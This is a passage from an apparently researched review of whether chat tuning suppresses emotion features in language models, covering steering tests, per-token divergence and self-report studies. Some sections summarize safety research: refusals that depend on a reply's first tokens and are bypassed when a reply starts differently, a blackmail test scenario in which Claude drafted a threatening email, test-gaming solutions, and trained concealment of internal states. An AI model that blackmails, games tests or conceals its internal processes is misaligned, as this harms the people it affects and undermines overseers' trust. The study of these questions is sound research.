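$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{w \in E}\ell_w(s) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N}\ell_w(s)$$

The slope for each model is then

$$\beta = \frac{S(s) - S(-s)}{2s}$$

for a small $s$. The main result is the ratio $\beta_{\text{tuned}} / \beta_{\text{base}}$. A ratio well below 1 would be evidence of gating, while a ratio near 1 would point to a quieter feature or a competing signal.

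The steering strength should be a fraction of the norm of each model's residual stream, because later layers rescale their input. The researcher should also measure how active the feature is on the unsteered text. If it is much more active in one model, the two slopes may come from different parts of a saturating curve. The comparison should then use points where the activation is the same.

To compare a feature across the base and tuned models, the researcher should derive a vector from each model's own activity and test both vectors in both models. If the tuned model responded weakly to the base vector but strongly to its own, tuning would have changed the feature's direction without weakening it. Random vectors of the same size would show whether the tuned model had become less sensitive in general, in which case a lower slope for sadness would not be evidence of a change specific to emotion.

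The test would be more informative if run on two kinds of text, such as a letter from a friend and an assistant's reply. If the tuned model's slope were normal in the letter but low in the reply, the gating would be specific to the assistant role. In a coding transcript, the researcher could also measure how "desperate" affects the tokens that begin a test-gaming solution. If it still raised those tokens as much as in the base model but had less effect on emotional words, post-training would have weakened the emotion's expression but not its influence on behavior.

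Hollowell has already released emotion vectors for every layer of all six Gemma 2 models but did no steering. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* lists steering the base 27B model with its vectors as an experiment still to run. It proposes adding them before, at and after layers 22–26, where the emotion words become readable, to test whether a vector has to be added at a particular depth to have an effect.

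The closest published comparison is Jeong's. Besides GPT-2, Jeong steered the base and tuned versions of four small models toward several emotions, adding the vector at every layer. The measure was how much the model's activity then moved along the emotion's own vector. These are the changes for three of the pairs:

| Steering | Llama 3.2 3B, base → tuned | Gemma 2 2B, base → tuned | Qwen2.5 1.5B, base → tuned |
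|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 17 → 19 | 67 → 70 | 423 → 438 |
| Hostile | 18 → 22 | 72 → 100 | 549 → 563 |
| Happy | 16 → 23 | 136 → 173 | 528 → 533 |
| Desperate | 32 → 49 | 115 → 137 | 879 → 876 |
| Average ratio of tuned to base | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The averages also include steering against calm. On this measure, tuning made Llama and Gemma 2 more responsive and left Qwen unchanged, whereas gating predicts that tuning makes models less responsive. The fourth pair, Gemma 3 1B, gave erratic results, again because nearly all of its activity points in one direction.

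This measure does not capture the effect on the words the model writes. Adding a vector at every layer raises the activity along that vector almost by definition. Jeong also scaled each added vector to the size of the residual stream, so if tuning had made Llama's stream a third larger, the ratio would be 1.33 with no change in how the model responds. An emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 steered texts, but Jeong reports only the combined total for all the models.

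The models' output also became incoherent at different rates. Jeong measured this by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. When the strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity increased 125-fold in base Llama and 44-fold in the tuned version, while both versions of Gemma 2 stayed coherent. At the higher strength, a difference between the two Llamas could reflect how quickly each becomes incoherent, so a paired test would have to use a much lower strength.

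## Whether suppression sits in the first tokens of a reply

Chat tuning could weaken the effect of emotion features at every token of a reply, or it could change only the opening. Changing the opening could be enough, because a reply that starts in a composed tone will usually stay composed even without further training. Safety researchers have found that refusals depend heavily on the opening words. Emotional tone probably depends on them less, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

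### How refusals depend on their opening

The original evidence comes from Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the chat-tuned versions 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

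The researchers then gave the base models the first few words of a refusal and let them continue. These are the percentages of replies that a judge model rated as harmful:

| Opening given to the base model | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
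| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat-tuned models gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. Starting a base model's reply with a five-word refusal therefore makes it behave almost as safely as a tuned one. In ordinary writing, people who have just refused a request seldom go on to fulfill it, and the base model has already learned that pattern.

To find where in a reply tuning makes a difference, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. For a request $x$ and the reply tokens $y_{<k}$ that come before position $k$, the per-token divergence is

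$$D_k = \sum_w \pi_{\text{tuned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $\pi$ is a model's probability for token $w$. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the models give identical probabilities, and large when the tuned model favors tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Both models read the same text, whether or not either would have written it. In this case the text was a set of harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked.

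In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model predicted the next word much as the base model did. This makes safety training fragile, because a reply that starts without the usual opening avoids most of the training's effect.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People writing example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so supervised fine-tuning data contains few such cases. In reinforcement learning, once the model's own replies nearly always open with a refusal, training almost never penalizes what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The base model can already continue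 a sufficiently long opening consistently, so training has little effect on the later tokens.

Part of this argument applies to tone. If a training example opens calmly, the base model may already assign high probability to a calm continuation, so training on the later words changes the model little. But a calm opening constrains the rest of a reply less than a refusal does. A letter of condolence can begin formally and become very emotional by the second paragraph. A reward model that gives higher scores to a professional tone can penalize that paragraph, so training can still affect tone late in a reply.

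### Small changes at many tokens

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues studied which words chat tuning changes in ordinary replies. They had chat-tuned models answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing the most likely token, and checked how highly the base model ranked each chosen token. For Llama 2 7B, the tuned model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

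The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "glad" and "sorry". Factual content changed much less. The divergence also shrank later in the reply, and soon after the fifth token the tuned model's choice was, on average, within the base model's top five.

The method isn't well suited to finding suppressed words, so this is only weak evidence that tuning leaves the tone of later sentences alone. It ranks only the tokens that the tuned model wrote, which exclude any word that tuning suppressed. Suppose the base model gives "heartbroken" a 40% chance and "sorry" a 30% chance, and tuning swaps the two. The tuned model writes "sorry", which ranks second in the base model, so Lin and colleagues would count this as only a marginal change, even though the tone is different. The base model also predicts each token from a reply that already sounds like an assistant,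 which may make its predictions more assistant-like.

KL divergence has a different weakness, which is that large changes dominate it. In the earlier worked example, tuning lowered the chance of "heartbroken" from about 7% to 1.6%. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the divergence at that position is only

$$0.016\,\ln\frac{0.016}{0.07} + 0.984\,\ln\frac{0.984}{0.93} \approx 0.03$$

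If tuning raises the chance of a particular opening token from 5% to 90%, the same calculation gives about 2.4, roughly 75 times as much. On a graph of divergence by position, the opening would show a tall spike, and the divergence at the suppressed emotional word would be almost invisible.

But emotional words can appear throughout a reply, not only in its opening. If a reply has 20 independent opportunities for an emotional word, lowering the chance at each from 7% to 1.6% lowers the chance of at least one from 77% to 28%. Tuning could therefore make replies much flatter through small changes at many tokens, while the divergence remained highest at the start. The main reason to doubt that results on refusals carry over to emotion is that a refusal usually depends on one early choice, while emotional tone comes from many word choices.

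### Different training, different token depth

More recent work shows that safety training can have large effects well beyond the opening of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the safety training. They retrained each model with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The standard version used the pairs in random order, while the curriculum version had three stages, starting with the pairs easiest for the model.

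They measured how much less likely training made each token of an unsafe reply:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This measure tracks the unwanted token itself, so a large change elsewhere in the vocabulary can't hide a small change in that token's probability. Across 200 unsafe replies per model, the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, standard training made a typical token about 27 times less likely, and the curriculum made it about 8,100 times less likely.

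Even the standard method had a strong effect long after the opening, which seems to conflict with the earlier results. One likely reason is that DPO trains directly on the rejected replies, including their later tokens, and the test replies came from the same dataset. The models Qi and colleagues examined had gone through their developers' full post-training.

The curriculum result is weaker evidence of a shift toward later tokens than it first appears. Total suppression over the first 128 positions roughly tripled, and suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. The effect therefore grew by a similar factor throughout the reply, without shifting toward later tokens. The order of the examples was also not the only difference, because Kumar and colleagues updated the reference model between stages. DPO discourages drifting away from this model, so updating it lets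 training move further from the starting point.

Other methods change where in the text the effect appears. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through safety questions. On safety prompts, these models diverge strongly from the base model throughout the reasoning and the final answer, but on general prompts they diverge very little. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The aligned and unaligned versions differ throughout the assessment, most of all around the token containing the decision, and then converge.

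Where the change appears in a reply depends on what developers train the model to do. The effect on emotional words could span the whole reply if developers reward a professional tone throughout, but it could be limited to the opening if they mainly teach the model a standard way to begin.

### Recognition that lasts longer than refusal

A model can still represent the harm in a reply after the point where it would normally refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by inserting another assistant header, the short sequence of tokens that marks the start of the assistant's turn in a chat, at many points in harmful and harmless replies. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's activity at the inserted header.

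The probe was over 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations, and the result was similar across several model families. On new harmful text, probes at the header still worked almost perfectly 2,500 tokens into the reply. When the researchers inserted the header and let the models continue from it, the better-aligned ones usually refused, though they would otherwise have continued the harmful reply.

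An emotion feature could behave in the same way, remaining readable hundreds of tokens into a reply but influencing the words much less than at the start. This would be gating that depends on token position. However, probes were much less accurate at the last ordinary token of the reply than at the inserted header, and the next word depends on the activity at that last token. The header may prompt the model to gather evidence from the whole conversation that it was not using mid-sentence. If so, the model formed the harm representation at the header, or at least made it much clearer there, and had not been blocking an already active representation at the ordinary tokens.

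This also affects how to interpret emotion probes. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotions in Claude at the colon that marks the start of the assistant's turn. An emotion that is easy to detect there may be harder to detect in the middle of the reply. Nobody seems to have inserted turn headers into emotional replies and compared probe readings at the headers with those at ordinary tokens.

### Emotion at the colon

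Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether activation at the colon predicts the tone of post-trained Claude's reply. The changes in activation between base and post-trained Claude don't show this. The test used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one that would suit a reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Claude's reply began, "I'm concerned about this decision."

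The model wrote 20 tokens for each prompt, and the researchers averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon just before the reply correlated with this average at .87, while readings at the user's final punctuation mark correlated at .59. The model therefore already represents much of the reply's emotional content when it starts writing, and this content doesn't just repeat the user's feelings.

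The gap between the two correlations partly reflects the choice of prompts. In a conversation where the user and the assistant are both delighted, the user's last token might predict the reply nearly as well as the colon does. Some emotions may also have high readings in almost all assistant text. "Loving", for instance, rose at the colon in all of these scenarios. If the correlation includes these constant differences between emotions, it could be high even if readings at the colon barely tracked differences between replies. Subtracting each emotion's average over many prompts would remove the constant differences.

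There are two ways to interpret the .87. The tone may be *set at the start*, with later words following from the opening the model chooses, or *renewed at each token*, with the model repeatedly using the conversation to work out which emotion is relevant. Since a transformer always recomputes its predictions at every token, "set at the start" here means that the base and tuned models, given the same opening, continue it with much the same emotional tone.

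Twenty tokens are too few to distinguish these possibilities, since they cover only the first sentence or so. The result is also a correlation. The activity at the colon and the tone of the reply may match because both depend on the user's message, so altering that activity might not change the tone.

Other results from Claude support renewal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. When a text describes two people with different emotions and later refers back to one, that person's emotion becomes active again in the later layers, while the other's stays low. They also looked for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stays active at every token, but found no convincing one. They suggest that the model may instead use attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

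If a tuned model retrieves the emotion repeatedly during a reply, it could weaken the emotion's effect on the words at each retrieval. The information it needs would still be available late in the reply. Zhang and Zhong trained a probe to identify the user's original emotion from activity during replies by Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and could still detect the emotion after hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded sooner. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) also found that activity generally became less aligned with the user's emotion toward the end of replies, in a small sample of one- and two-sentence replies from Llama 3.2 3B. But a reply to an angry complaint keeps discussing the complaint, so these measurements may partly reflect the topic.

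There is also evidence that early words can have lasting effects. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the first token of a model's reasoning, such as "First" or "Okay", influences the length of the reasoning, although neither word specifies a length. The paper suggests that models learn during training which expressions go with which kinds of text. "Oh no" and "I understand" could similarly lead to replies with very different tones. This would be compatible with renewal, since the model may recompute the tone at each token and still give a lot of weight to the words it has already written.

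### Testing tone after the opening

In the closest existing test, Soligo and colleagues compared how base and chat-tuned models continue the same partial replies. The tuned models still differed from their base models once the text had reached its first emotional phrase. If the opening alone determined the tone, they should have matched by that point, so post-training evidently changed more than how a reply begins.

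Extremely distressed openings had a larger influence, and no model consistently recovered from them. When the researchers replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note saying they had been omitted, about 14% of its replies were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when it could see them. Hiding the replies removed the record of failed attempts as well as the emotional language, so the difference can't be attributed to tone alone. The results suggest that existing text sustains an emotion and that post-training also affects how the model continues it.

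These scores cover whole continuations. A tuned model might open with a few calmer words and then continue as the base model would, or it might make emotional words less likely throughout. Telling these cases apart requires measuring at each position in the reply, and no published study appears to have done this for emotion.

A suitable measure is the total probability that each model gives to a set of emotional tokens $E$:

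$$\delta_E(t) = \log P_{\text{base}}(E \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{tuned}}(E \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive value means tuning has made emotional words less likely at that position. The fall from 7% to 1.6% gives a value of about 1.5, so this measure would easily detect a change that barely affects KL divergence. It needs a comparison with equally common neutral words, as in the paired steering test, because a tuned model that is generally more confident will make uncommon words of every kind less likely.

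Both models should process the same replies, some with a composed opening and some with an emotional one. Suppose a user's dog has died, and one reply begins "I'm sorry for your loss" while another begins "Oh no, I'm heartbroken for you". If the tone is set at the start, $\delta_E$ should be high at the first few positions and then fall close to zero after either opening. If tuning suppresses emotion throughout, $\delta_E$ should stay positive even after the emotional opening. It might even be higher there, which would suggest that the tuned model counteracts an emotional tone once it appears.

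The later text also has to contain places where an emotional word would be natural, since a list of practical steps would give such words low probabilities in both models. Context also matters when using a fixed list of emotional tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and found that their predictions can differ a lot for a word in one context and hardly at all for the same word in another. "The" was among the most common words at positions with high divergence, but divergence was low at most of its occurrences. "Sorry" in a condolence and "sorry" in a correction to some arithmetic should therefore count separately.

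A positive $\delta_E$ late in the reply would show that the suppression continues, but not whether gating causes it. To test for gating, researchers would have to repeat the paired steering test at several positions in the reply. If the tuned model responded less than the base model only near the opening, the gating would be confined to the first tokens. If it also responded less hundreds of tokens later, the gating would continue through the reply.

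## Emotion that is represented but not voiced

How much emotion a chat-tuned model shows depends on the prompt and on whose voice it writes in. One line of instructions can turn mostly neutral replies into sad ones, and some models agree with statements of distress far more often when answering as an imaginary person than as themselves. Chat tuning therefore doesn't remove the ability to write emotionally. It is harder to tell whether the assistant suppresses an active emotion representation or has learned that emotional words don't suit its role.

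### One line in the system prompt

Zhang and Zhong tested how easily the default tone changes. They had the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B answer emotional and neutral posts under three system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before the user's message. One was empty, one read "You are very emotional", and one told the model to stay calm and composed. Another model then judged the emotion of each reply. The table shows how often a reply had the same emotion as the post:

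| Emotion of the post | Qwen, empty | Qwen, emotional | Qwen, calm | Llama, empty | Llama, emotional | Llama, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18% | 9% | 6% | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| Disgust | 14% | 7% | 3% | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Fear | 40% | 48% | 32% | 37% | 50% | 42% |
| Sadness | 56% | 95% | 51% | 49% | 82% | 51% |
| Joy | 81% | 76% | 73% | 58% | 56% | 60% |
| Surprise | 17% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
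| Neutral | 83% | 21% | 84% | 88% | 33% | 83% |

With no instructions, both models match joy far more often than anger or disgust, so their default tone mutes some emotions more than others. The calm prompt makes little difference in most rows, presumably because the default tone is already calm.

The emotional prompt had a much larger effect, but mainly on sadness. Most joyful posts still got joyful replies, but both models also replied sadly to many posts that weren't sad. Only 15% of their sad replies were to sad posts, compared with about 50% under the empty prompt.

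A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the tuned models must already have had whatever they needed to write these sad replies, which is hard to reconcile with erasure. Zhang and Zhong's probe results also count against erasure. When base and tuned models read the same raw posts, new probes did slightly better on the tuned version of all four Qwen3 models and 2 to 4 percentage points worse on the tuned version of all three Llama models. With the posts in chat format, probes did better on every tuned model than on its base version.

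The emotional prompt did not bring back anger, but that doesn't establish a deeper block, because "very emotional" is not an instruction to be angry. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B for angry replies, they got them 96% of the time. The reversal also doesn't show how the default tone works. The prompt could make a sadness feature more active, strengthen its path to the words, or weaken a competing preference for neutral phrasing.

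Zhang and Zhong tested replies only from tuned models, and their labels are noisy. One of their examples of a sad post reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

### Answering an angry user

Claude appears to represent the assistant's emotion separately from the user's, and the two can differ, so the low figures for anger needn't mean suppression. Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. For a given emotion, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The speaker vectors were very similar on human and assistant turns, and replacing the two roles with generic names made little difference.

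The researchers then steered Claude's reply to "Hi, Claude." Claude apologized when they used the vector for an angry conversation partner and offered reassurance when they used the one for a frightened partner. The speaker emotions closest to the other person's anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". Across all the emotions, when one person was more energized, the other tended to be less so (r = −.47), but pleasantness showed almost no such relationship.

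A calm reply to an angry user could therefore come from a working emotional path that leads from the user's anger to the assistant's contrition. The model may have learned this pattern from human conversation before chat tuning. But Claude also wrote the dialogues, so the vectors may partly reflect what Claude tends to write as a suitable response.

If the model uses the same emotion vectors for every speaker, any suppression specific to the assistant has to come from something else, such as a representation of the assistant's role. Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that Claude also has assistant-specific emotion vectors that they missed.

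### Characters who hide their feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether a probe could identify an emotion that a character doesn't express. Each text first briefly described the character's situation and emotion, then gave the character's own words. They trained one probe on five kinds of text together to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
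|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | .713 |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | .760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | .386 |
| Tells a story about people with another emotion | .760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | .826 |

The opening description states the hidden emotion outright, and the model can attend to it, so the .760 accuracy is weaker evidence of a feeling kept below the surface than it seems. The dialogue may also contain clues. For most of these conditions, a model wrote the description and the dialogue together, and a character hiding anger may talk differently from one hiding fear, even if the instructions forbid hints. The neutral-topic condition removes most such clues because it adds only a new description to the start of ordinary conversations. Accuracy there was .386, still almost six times chance.

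Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that the probe found a general representation of hidden emotion. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages that scored highest had little emotional content. They suspect that it learned quirks of the training dialogues. The probe was also reading the emotions of fictional characters, so its accuracy is not evidence that the assistant hides emotions of its own.

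### Vectors for deflected emotion

In the same investigation, Sofroniew and colleagues analyzed the dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a third promotion but calmly tells a coworker that the successful candidate will do well. The dialogues pair each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion, with 100 dialogues per pair. The researchers averaged the activity on the character's turns for each hidden emotion, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and applied their usual cleaning step.

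Suppose the activity is roughly the sum of a part $h_e$ for the hidden emotion and a part $s_d$ for the displayed one. Before cleaning, the vector for emotion $e$ is then

$$v_e = (h_e - \bar{h}) - \frac{1}{14}(s_e - \bar{s})$$

where the bars are averages over the 15 emotions. The displayed emotions nearly cancel out. The small negative term remains because a character who is hiding anger never displays it. A bigger difficulty is that every character in these dialogues who feels anger also conceals it, so $h_e$ could represent the anger, the concealment, or both.

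These vectors seem to represent emotion that is being concealed, so the researchers call them *emotion deflection* vectors. The one for anger is most active on phrases like "I am not angry" and "it's okay", in situations where anger would be natural. The deflection vectors point in very different directions from the ordinary emotion vectors, and the one for anger is closer to the vectors for "docile" and "hurt" than to the one for "angry".

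Steering could make a character deny an emotion. In one prompt, David is afraid because Jack has threatened to kill him over a debt. Without steering, David tells a friend about the threat. With the fear-deflection vector added, he replies, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." By contrast, subtracting the ordinary sadness vector made a grieving character say he was excited. The result for anger deflection was less clear, because a betrayed husband talked about being hurt but did not deny being angry.

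The vectors for negative emotions also promote the names of those emotions in the logit lens. This makes sense, because a denial such as "I'm not afraid" contains the word "afraid". It also makes it harder to measure suppression by the logits of emotional words, since a model that denies an emotion may name it more often than one that shows it.

These vectors could be part of a learned signal not to show emotion. When users told Claude about injustices, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's life savings, Claude did not suppress its negative reaction, and the anger deflection vector stayed inactive. When users insulted Claude itself, it answered calmly, and the anger deflection vector became active on Claude's turn while the ordinary anger vector did not. This seems to fit better with a separate signal that favors composure than with gating of the ordinary anger vector, because that vector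 was not active.

It is unclear whether chat tuning created that signal. The vectors come from dialogues between human characters, and people in human writing often insist they are fine, so the base model may well have these vectors too. They are also active in cases that have little to do with concealment. Some strongly positive prompts activate them, and the fear deflection vector was active in a therapy role-play while Claude was voicing its uncensored thoughts.

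Researchers could compare the deflection vectors in base and post-trained Claude on the same insults. They could also subtract the anger deflection vector during Claude's replies to see whether angry words become more likely.

Some evidence already suggests that the deflection vectors don't represent a hidden anger that drives behavior. In the blackmail scenario, the anger deflection vector was active while Claude drafted its polite, threatening email. But steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often Claude blackmailed, unlike steering with the "desperate" vector.

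Sofroniew and colleagues worry that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to conceal its internal processes, and that this could generalize to other kinds of dishonesty. The deflection vectors suggest that Claude already represents what such concealment looks like in people, but they don't show that training has taught the assistant to do it.

### Distress in oneself and in others

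The broadest comparison of base and tuned models on this question uses questionnaires. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 base models from 11 organizations with their post-trained versions. They asked each model how far it agreed with statements about itself and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. One set of 24 statements, which includes "even little things can make me happy", covers warmth, absorption, meaning and similar qualities. Another 24 cover distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions that an assistant isn't supposed to have, such as gaining power.

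Post-training raised the warmth score in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average. The distress score rose by .04 on average, but changes in individual models ranged from a drop of .39 to a rise of .41. In one of the largest drops, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from .47 to .08, while the score of a similar-sized model from the previous Qwen generation rose.

Among post-trained models, larger ones had lower distress scores (r = −.42), while among base models the score had almost no relationship with the number of parameters (r = .11). Plisiecki and colleagues found this pattern while exploring the data, so it needs confirmation in new models. But it is fairly robust, since larger post-trained models scored lower within each of the 11 organizations.

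They also asked models to respond to the same statements the way a typical person would. In a separate set of 41 chat assistants, the quarter with the lowest distress scores averaged .19 when answering as themselves and .47 when simulating a person. The quarter with the highest scores averaged .54 and .58. The low-scoring models can evidently claim distress when simulating a person but don't apply those claims to themselves.

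Part of this difference is a selection effect, because a group chosen for its low scores on one measure will usually look less extreme on another. But the scores were very stable over eight months (r = .93), so chance can't explain most of the difference.

Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They subtract a model's own distress score $S$ from its score as a simulated person $H$, and report that this gap correlates with $S$ at −.45 in base models and −.86 in post-trained ones. Since $S$ is part of the gap, some negative correlation is inevitable. If $S$ and $H$ were unrelated and varied equally, it would be

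$$\text{corr}(S,\, H - S) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -.71$$

Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the smaller study and rely on the average scores there instead.

They call the reluctance to claim distress "attribution gating", which differs from a fall in path strength. They made no internal measurements, so a model that denies being anxious could have an inactive anxiety feature, a weakened path from that feature to its answer, or a separate rule about describing itself. The answers are also numbers on a rating scale, which are weak evidence of whether the model would use a word like "heartbroken" in conversation.

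The comparison of base and tuned models also mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of answer format, because the tuned models answered in chat format while the researchers forced the base models to choose a number from the scale. The relationship with size among post-trained models doesn't have this problem.

### Gates on claims of experience

Other researchers have used the word "gate" for whatever determines whether a model says it has experiences. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked what, if anything, they were experiencing. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In the control conditions, six of the seven almost never did, but Claude 4 Opus reported experiences in every trial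 when simply asked.

To look for a mechanism, Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features related to deception and role-play. After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. Suppression also produced more truthful answers than amplification on a test of common misconceptions (44% versus 20%). The researchers suggest that the model may be playing a role when it *denies* experience.

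*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) favors a different explanation, that a model may reproduce the way people describe themselves without representing this as a performance. Berg and colleagues also list this possibility among their limitations. If it is correct, the model's claims could be false even without deception-related activity. Higher scores on factual questions don't show that the claims are true either, because nobody knows the correct answer to the question about consciousness.

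This kind of gate could operate independently of emotional tone, because a model can call a user's news heartbreaking while denying that it feels anything, or claim to be conscious in a flat tone. Berg and colleagues steered deception features and measured a yes-or-no claim. They did not measure how much a sadness feature raises the logits of sad words, or compare Llama with its base version.

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) describes a "permission gate" on introspective language. Dadfar prompted Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing and invent words for what it found. One prompt was neutral, and the other described the model as only statistical pattern-matching with no inner life. In half the runs, Dadfar steered the model with a vector that separates self-examination from ordinary description. Dadfar then counted words like "pulse" and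 "shimmer" per 1,000 characters.

| Introspective words per 1,000 characters | Unsteered | Steered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 13.84 | 16.59 | 2.75 |
| Prompt denying an inner life | 10.50 | 13.55 | 3.05 |

The prompt had a larger effect than the steering, relative to the variation between runs. Dadfar interprets this as a sign that a gate controls how much introspective content reaches the output. But the size of the steering effect depends on the strength the researcher chooses, so we can't learn much about the mechanism by comparing the two effects.

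The gains, which are more informative, were about equal. If the denying prompt weakened the path from the vector to the words, the same push should have had less effect under that prompt. The result therefore fits lower activation or a competing signal better than gating in the sense of a weaker path. Introspective prompts also activated the vector 2.4 times as strongly as denying ones. However, the word counts are only a rough stand-in for logits, and the steered neutral figure excludes nine runs in which the model got stuck repeating itself.

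### What an assistant can accurately say about itself

Post-training may also have taught models what an assistant can accurately say about itself, without blocking any emotion. An assistant has no body or grandmother, so it shouldn't say that its heart is racing or that it misses its grandmother, though it can still write these things for a fictional character. On this view, a model's answers of .19 for itself and .47 for a person reflect a reasonable distinction.

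Some of the questionnaire results fit this explanation. Base models already attribute distress to a simulated person slightly more often than to themselves, by .09 on average, so the distinction doesn't come entirely from post-training. Larger models may also claim less distress after post-training because they have learned more about what they are.

The results for pain in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) are similar. An artificially added pain state changed a model's behavior and could still be read where the model formed its answer. But however the model was asked about the state, it reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model could learn to name the state without error, so it may simply never have learned to connect the state to a report. In that case, post-training had no existing connection to suppress.

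The paired steering test could show whether tuning affects self-description in particular. Researchers would add the same sadness vector before "I'm heartbroken" and before "you must be heartbroken", in both the base and tuned models. With $\beta$ as the slope of the emotional word's logit relative to neutral words, the comparison is

$$R = \frac{\beta_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{self}} / \beta_{\text{base}}^{\text{self}}}{\beta_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{other}} / \beta_{\text{base}}^{\text{other}}}$$

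If tuning suppressed emotional words in general, $R$ would be close to 1. A value well below 1 would mean that tuning mainly weakened the model's claims about itself, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become more accurate about itself or was concealing something.

Training for accuracy can't fully explain these changes, because post-training also makes models claim more warmth. For a language model, "Even little things can make me happy" is no easier to verify than a statement about feeling tense. If developers were only teaching models to avoid unsupported claims about their inner lives, both scores should have fallen. The rise in claimed warmth suggests that post-training also gives the assistant a particular personality, in which some emotions are more acceptable than others.

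## Whether suppression has one location or many

Post-training may make some emotions less acceptable for the assistant to express, but it is unclear where in the network this happens. The cause might be one component or many small changes throughout the model. If it is one component, removing it should bring the emotional words back. The emotion studies tentatively suggest many changes. Tuning alters emotion representations at several depths, and turning down the most obvious candidate for a single cause, a feature tied to the assistant persona, did not bring back emotional language. Research on refusals, toxicity, politics and moral judgment has mixed results, and in one case tuning seems to have strengthened a path.

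### What would count as one location

Suppression could be localized in three ways. It could depend on a single direction in the residual stream or a single unit, such as a neuron. It could also depend on a band of neighboring layers, or act at only a few token positions, such as the opening of a reply. Suppression could be localized in several of these ways at once, or in only one, as when a single direction affects the output at every layer and token.

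The usual test is ablation, which means removing a component and seeing what changes. In the earlier worked example, the net effect on the logit of "heartbroken" was 2.0 in the base model and 0.5 in the tuned one. If $S$ is this net effect and $C$ is whatever the researcher removes from the tuned model, the share of the loss that comes back is

$$R(C) = \frac{S_{\text{tuned without } C} - S_{\text{tuned}}}{S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{tuned}}}$$

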